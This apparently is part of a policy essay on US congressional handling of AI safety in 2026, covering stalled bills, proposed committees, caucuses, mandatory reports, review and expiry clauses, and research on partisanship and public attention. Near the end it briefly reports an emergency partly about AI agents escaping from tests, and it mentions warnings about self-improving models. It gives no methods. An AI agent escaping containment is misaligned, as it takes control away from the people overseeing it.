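Interest was returning well before autumn. In June, Democrats introduced several AI bills under pressure from worried voters, according to PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026). The FRONTIER Act and the attack on Hugging Face followed in July. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that the race to build self-improving models might end in human extinction. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that his resignation was the main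 motive for a safety bill that Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating with Ted Cruz and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune.

The House was due to leave for recess on 17 September. That week some House Democrats called on Speaker Mike Johnson to delay it until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reports that 107 of them signed a letter on 16 September asking Johnson to cancel the seven-week break. "We have legislative proposals ready," said Lori Trahan. "We just need the willpower to move them forward." Johnson didn't cancel it, and the House went home until after the midterm elections, according to *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (McDaniel, 2026).

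The Senate stayed a little longer, and two senators from different parties, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, pressed for a vote on their own AI bill. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) called this a rare moment of agreement. But by 29 September the wider talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). News From The States (2026) judged in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly have passed by then was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

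As with the Senate group's 2024 report, ignorance doesn't explain the inaction, since several members knew the subject well and had text ready.

In November the Democrats won control of both chambers, starting in January 2027. AI safety then became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. Senator Hickenlooper (2026), a Colorado Democrat, wrote to the two candidates, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. He said the Senate was moving too slowly on AI and suggested a select committee to keep a "constant spotlight" on it. Van Hollen replied with a plan to pass existing bipartisan bills, create a joint committee of both chambers and reopen the Office of Technology Assessment, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). Schumer's spokesperson said the incoming committee chairs were already preparing an AI agenda for January.

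On 7 December Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, went further and called for an immediate pause on advanced AI development and data centre construction (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). The people taking these steps will soon have more power, but Congress had still passed no frontier safety law by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, notes that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign, so many new members may not feel that voters sent them to deal with it.

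### What each device can compel

While interest in AI is high, a legislature can set up arrangements that keep some people working on AI after that interest fades. These arrangements differ in how much work they require.

| Device | What someone has to do | What depends on goodwill |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent or select committee | Witnesses must obey its subpoenas | Whether the chair schedules AI |
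| Caucus or all-party group | Nothing | All of its work |
| Task force | Usually deliver a report | Whether anyone acts on it |
| Mandatory report | An agency or company must send it | Whether anyone reads it |
| Review clause | A named official must examine the law | Whether legislators amend the law |
| Expiry clause | Legislators must vote or lose the law | Whether they debate it properly |
| Hearings fixed by law | An official must appear | Whether members prepare |
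| Contact from constituents | Nothing | Whether people write and offices respond |

**Committees** are the strongest of these because they have staff, money and legal powers. In September, Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a Senate select committee on AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In the House, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu have led a push for a select committee with subpoena power. LaCasse points out that Democrats on committees that already oversee AI may not want to share that oversight. Select committees also often lack the power to send bills to the floor, and they usually end with the Congress that created them.

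Slotkin (2026) wants a joint committee with full power over AI laws and oversight. Her model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). That committee lasted three decades and held its members' attention. They became specialists, and the law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep them fully informed. But the committee also became one of the nuclear industry's main promoters, and Congress abolished it in 1977. Baumgartner and Jones treat nuclear power as a leading case of a closed group of specialists that kept critics out. A single AI committee would likewise give the companies' lobbyists one obvious place to go. Van Hollen's plan, in which the existing committees would also oversee AI, would be slower and more contentious, but harder for the industry to capture.

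**Caucuses and all-party groups** are clubs of interested members. George Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November. Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026) lists 26 other founding members. Counting the chairs, eight of the 29 members are Republicans, more than the White House's opposition to regulation would suggest. The caucus plans to endorse bills, connect offices with experts, give members outside the relevant committees a way to contribute, and bring in developers and officials to brief members after a serious incident. These briefings may be the most useful part, since members are most willing to learn just after something has gone wrong.

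But a caucus can't subpoena a company or amend a bill. Earlier AI caucuses, founded in the House in 2017 and the Senate in 2019, didn't prevent the retreat of 2025. In September 2026 the AI working group of the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), another bipartisan group in the House, sent President Trump a letter asking for coordination with China on testing and incident reports, but he was free to ignore it. Britain's All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, which also dates from 2017, is run by an outside organisation with money from corporate sponsors, which is a further weakness.

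**Task forces** have a clear job but are temporary. The House's AI task force ended with the Congress that created it, and nobody had to respond to its report. British select committees do slightly better, because the government is expected to answer their reports within two months. In August 2023 the Commons science committee urged ministers to include an AI bill in the next King's Speech, the government's yearly list of planned laws. The government responded to the report, but the speech contained no such bill.

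**Mandatory reports**, such as California's yearly summaries of AI incidents, arrive whether or not AI is in the news. Congress had required so many reports that in 1995 it passed a law to end most of the regular ones. That law ended the Federal Reserve's twice-yearly report on monetary policy in 2000, but Congress valued the report enough to restore it within months.

The Federal Reserve is also the best model for **regular hearings**. By law, its chair must testify to committees in both chambers twice a year, even when inflation isn't a concern. Congress could require the same of the government's AI evaluators, who would tell members what the newest models can do, which dangers the tests couldn't rule out, and which legal thresholds are out of date. Some members would spend their time on other topics, as they do with the Federal Reserve. At present, most sessions follow a scare. After the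 attack on Hugging Face, Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions, and Bernie Sanders planned a closed briefing for colleagues with Geoffrey Hinton and others, according to LaCasse. A closed session lets members ask naive questions, but it leaves no public record for those who join Congress later.

Review clauses require someone to re-examine a law after a set time. The UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which governs surveillance, made the Home Secretary report on how it was working after about five and a half years. The report appeared in February 2023, and Parliament amended the act the next year. One weakness was that the Home Secretary was reviewing powers that the Home Office itself uses. An AI law would also need a much earlier review.

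**Expiry clauses** are harder to ignore but riskier. In September 2025, a US law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed during a dispute over government funding, despite wide support. Congress revived it temporarily in November. If a frontier AI law expired in the same way, companies that disliked it could get rid of it by waiting. Expiry suits a clause that stops the states from acting, because the states would regain their powers if Congress did nothing. For reporting duties, a compulsory review is better, with the law staying in force meanwhile.

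### Whether public attention reaches politicians

Constituents can make a subject hard for a legislator to drop, even though they can't compel action before the next election. Foster told Politico that AI is consistently one of the top issues voters raise with him. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. A member can infer from this that action would be popular, but not whether to require audits or licences.

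*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) tested whether politicians follow public discussion of AI. The study collected about 4.9 million public Twitter messages on AI from 2017 to 2019, and 1,477 from members of Congress. It sorted the messages by whether they treated AI as an issue of ethics, innovation or international competition, then used statistical models to test whether a rise in public messages tended to come before a rise in congressional ones.

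Congress followed the public's lead only when people discussed AI in general or its economic side, not when they discussed its ethical and social effects. Yet members raised ethics in 28% of their messages, compared with 5% of the public's. They may have been taking that subject from experts and advocates.

Schiff warns that these methods give only limited evidence of causation, because the same event could prompt the public first and politicians a little later. The data also come from a quiet period, when the average member posted about AI less than once a year, and the study had no separate category for AI safety. The study therefore gives campaigners some reason to think that public discussion gets AI onto the agenda, but less reason to think that it determines which AI issues politicians take up, so a campaign about extinction might lead to a bill on electricity prices.

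### How AI became partisan

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied how state legislators handled AI before the parties had fixed positions on it. They surveyed 129 legislators' offices in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and examined four debates over AI regulation that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois enacted between 2019 and 2022. They found broad support in both parties, even for fairly strict rules, and identified four things that can set off a partisan fight:

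- how people define the problem, for example as racial bias or as competition with China
- which policy tool they propose
- who speaks for it, since civil rights groups and technology executives can each put off one party, while academics are more acceptable to both
- which existing area of policy the bill falls into

The last of these leads to what they call "subsystem shopping". AI had no committee or lobby of its own, so sponsors could attach it to whichever policy area seemed likely to meet the least opposition. The sponsor of a bill on AI in insurance, for instance, might present it as ordinary insurance regulation to avoid existing disputes over race or policing. Agreement became harder as AI became tied to subjects already associated with one party, as lobbyists organised, and as legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones.

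The survey had a response rate of about 2%, and those who answered were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. The case studies covered only laws that passed, so they can't show that the four triggers caused other bills to fail. The evidence on party control is mixed. Parinandi found more AI policy in states under unified Democratic control, but according to Jacobson and colleagues, a 2024 paper by Parinandi and others found that such control did not explain which states passed AI laws.

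Positions can soften again. In April 2025 Cruz accused an AI policy group of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched Biden-era censorship, as Kraus recounts. Seventeen months later Cruz was negotiating a safety bill with a Democrat. Other signs point toward more partisanship. Hickenlooper's letter argued that a select committee would help position Democrats as the party Americans trust, and Slotkin told Popli that Republicans "had their shot and they did absolutely nothing." Such lines may win a primary, but they make it harder to win Republican votes in the Senate, which normally needs 60 votes to end debate. Hickenlooper expects at most 56 Democratic seats, so an AI bill would need at least four Republicans, and many more to override a veto.

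### Whether more attention helps informed work

Nearly everyone who wants AI legislation wants more public attention to it, and with good reason, since leaders seldom give floor time to a subject that voters ignore. Low attention also risks what Schiff, citing the political scientist William Gormley, calls "board room politics," in which officials and the industry settle complex subjects among themselves.

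But attention also gives the parties a reason to fight over a subject. On 16 September 2026, members sent two letters to House leaders about AI. The letter attacking the recess got 107 signatures, all from Democrats, while the cross-party letter that Trahan and Beyer organised got ten. In *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, Nix (2026) found lawmakers under mounting pressure and in little agreement about what to do. A member who has just denounced the other party on television will also find it harder to admit in a briefing that one of that party's objections is sound.

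High attention probably helps a bill get a vote but makes the bill harder to write well. Nobody has tested this by comparing bills from quiet and noisy periods, and September is only one case. If this is right, teaching and drafting should happen mostly in quiet periods, when members have less to gain from a fight.

### Using the quiet periods

In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone, who advises the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, accepts that political interest in AI safety will rise and fall, and suggests three kinds of work. Advocates can try to raise interest with better arguments. They can develop policies that reduce AI risks and also serve a goal politicians already have, such as preparing for cyberattacks on power grids, as long as the second benefit is genuine. They can also prepare blueprints for rules that cannot pass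 today, so that these are ready when an incident or a startling new AI ability raises political interest.

The FRONTIER Act was an accidental test of the third idea. Congress had a bipartisan text in July (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*), weeks before the September alarm. The bill still didn't pass, because having a finished bill doesn't force the Speaker to schedule a vote. The text also didn't quite fit the emergency, which was partly about agents escaping from tests, and one of the bill's sponsors had to start pressing for language on containment.

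Nobody can predict which incident will come first, so several short drafts may be more useful than one long bill. A committee could keep separate clauses ready for an escaped agent, a stolen model, an attack on a hospital network and a biological threat. With each clause, its staff could file a list of existing powers, a rough cost, the strongest objection, and the names of a Republican and a Democrat who have agreed to sponsor it. Someone would have to update the file about every six months. During a quiet period, members could also ask a committee's chair to promise a hearing within 30 days of any incident that meets an agreed definition. The chair could break that promise, but would then have to explain why.
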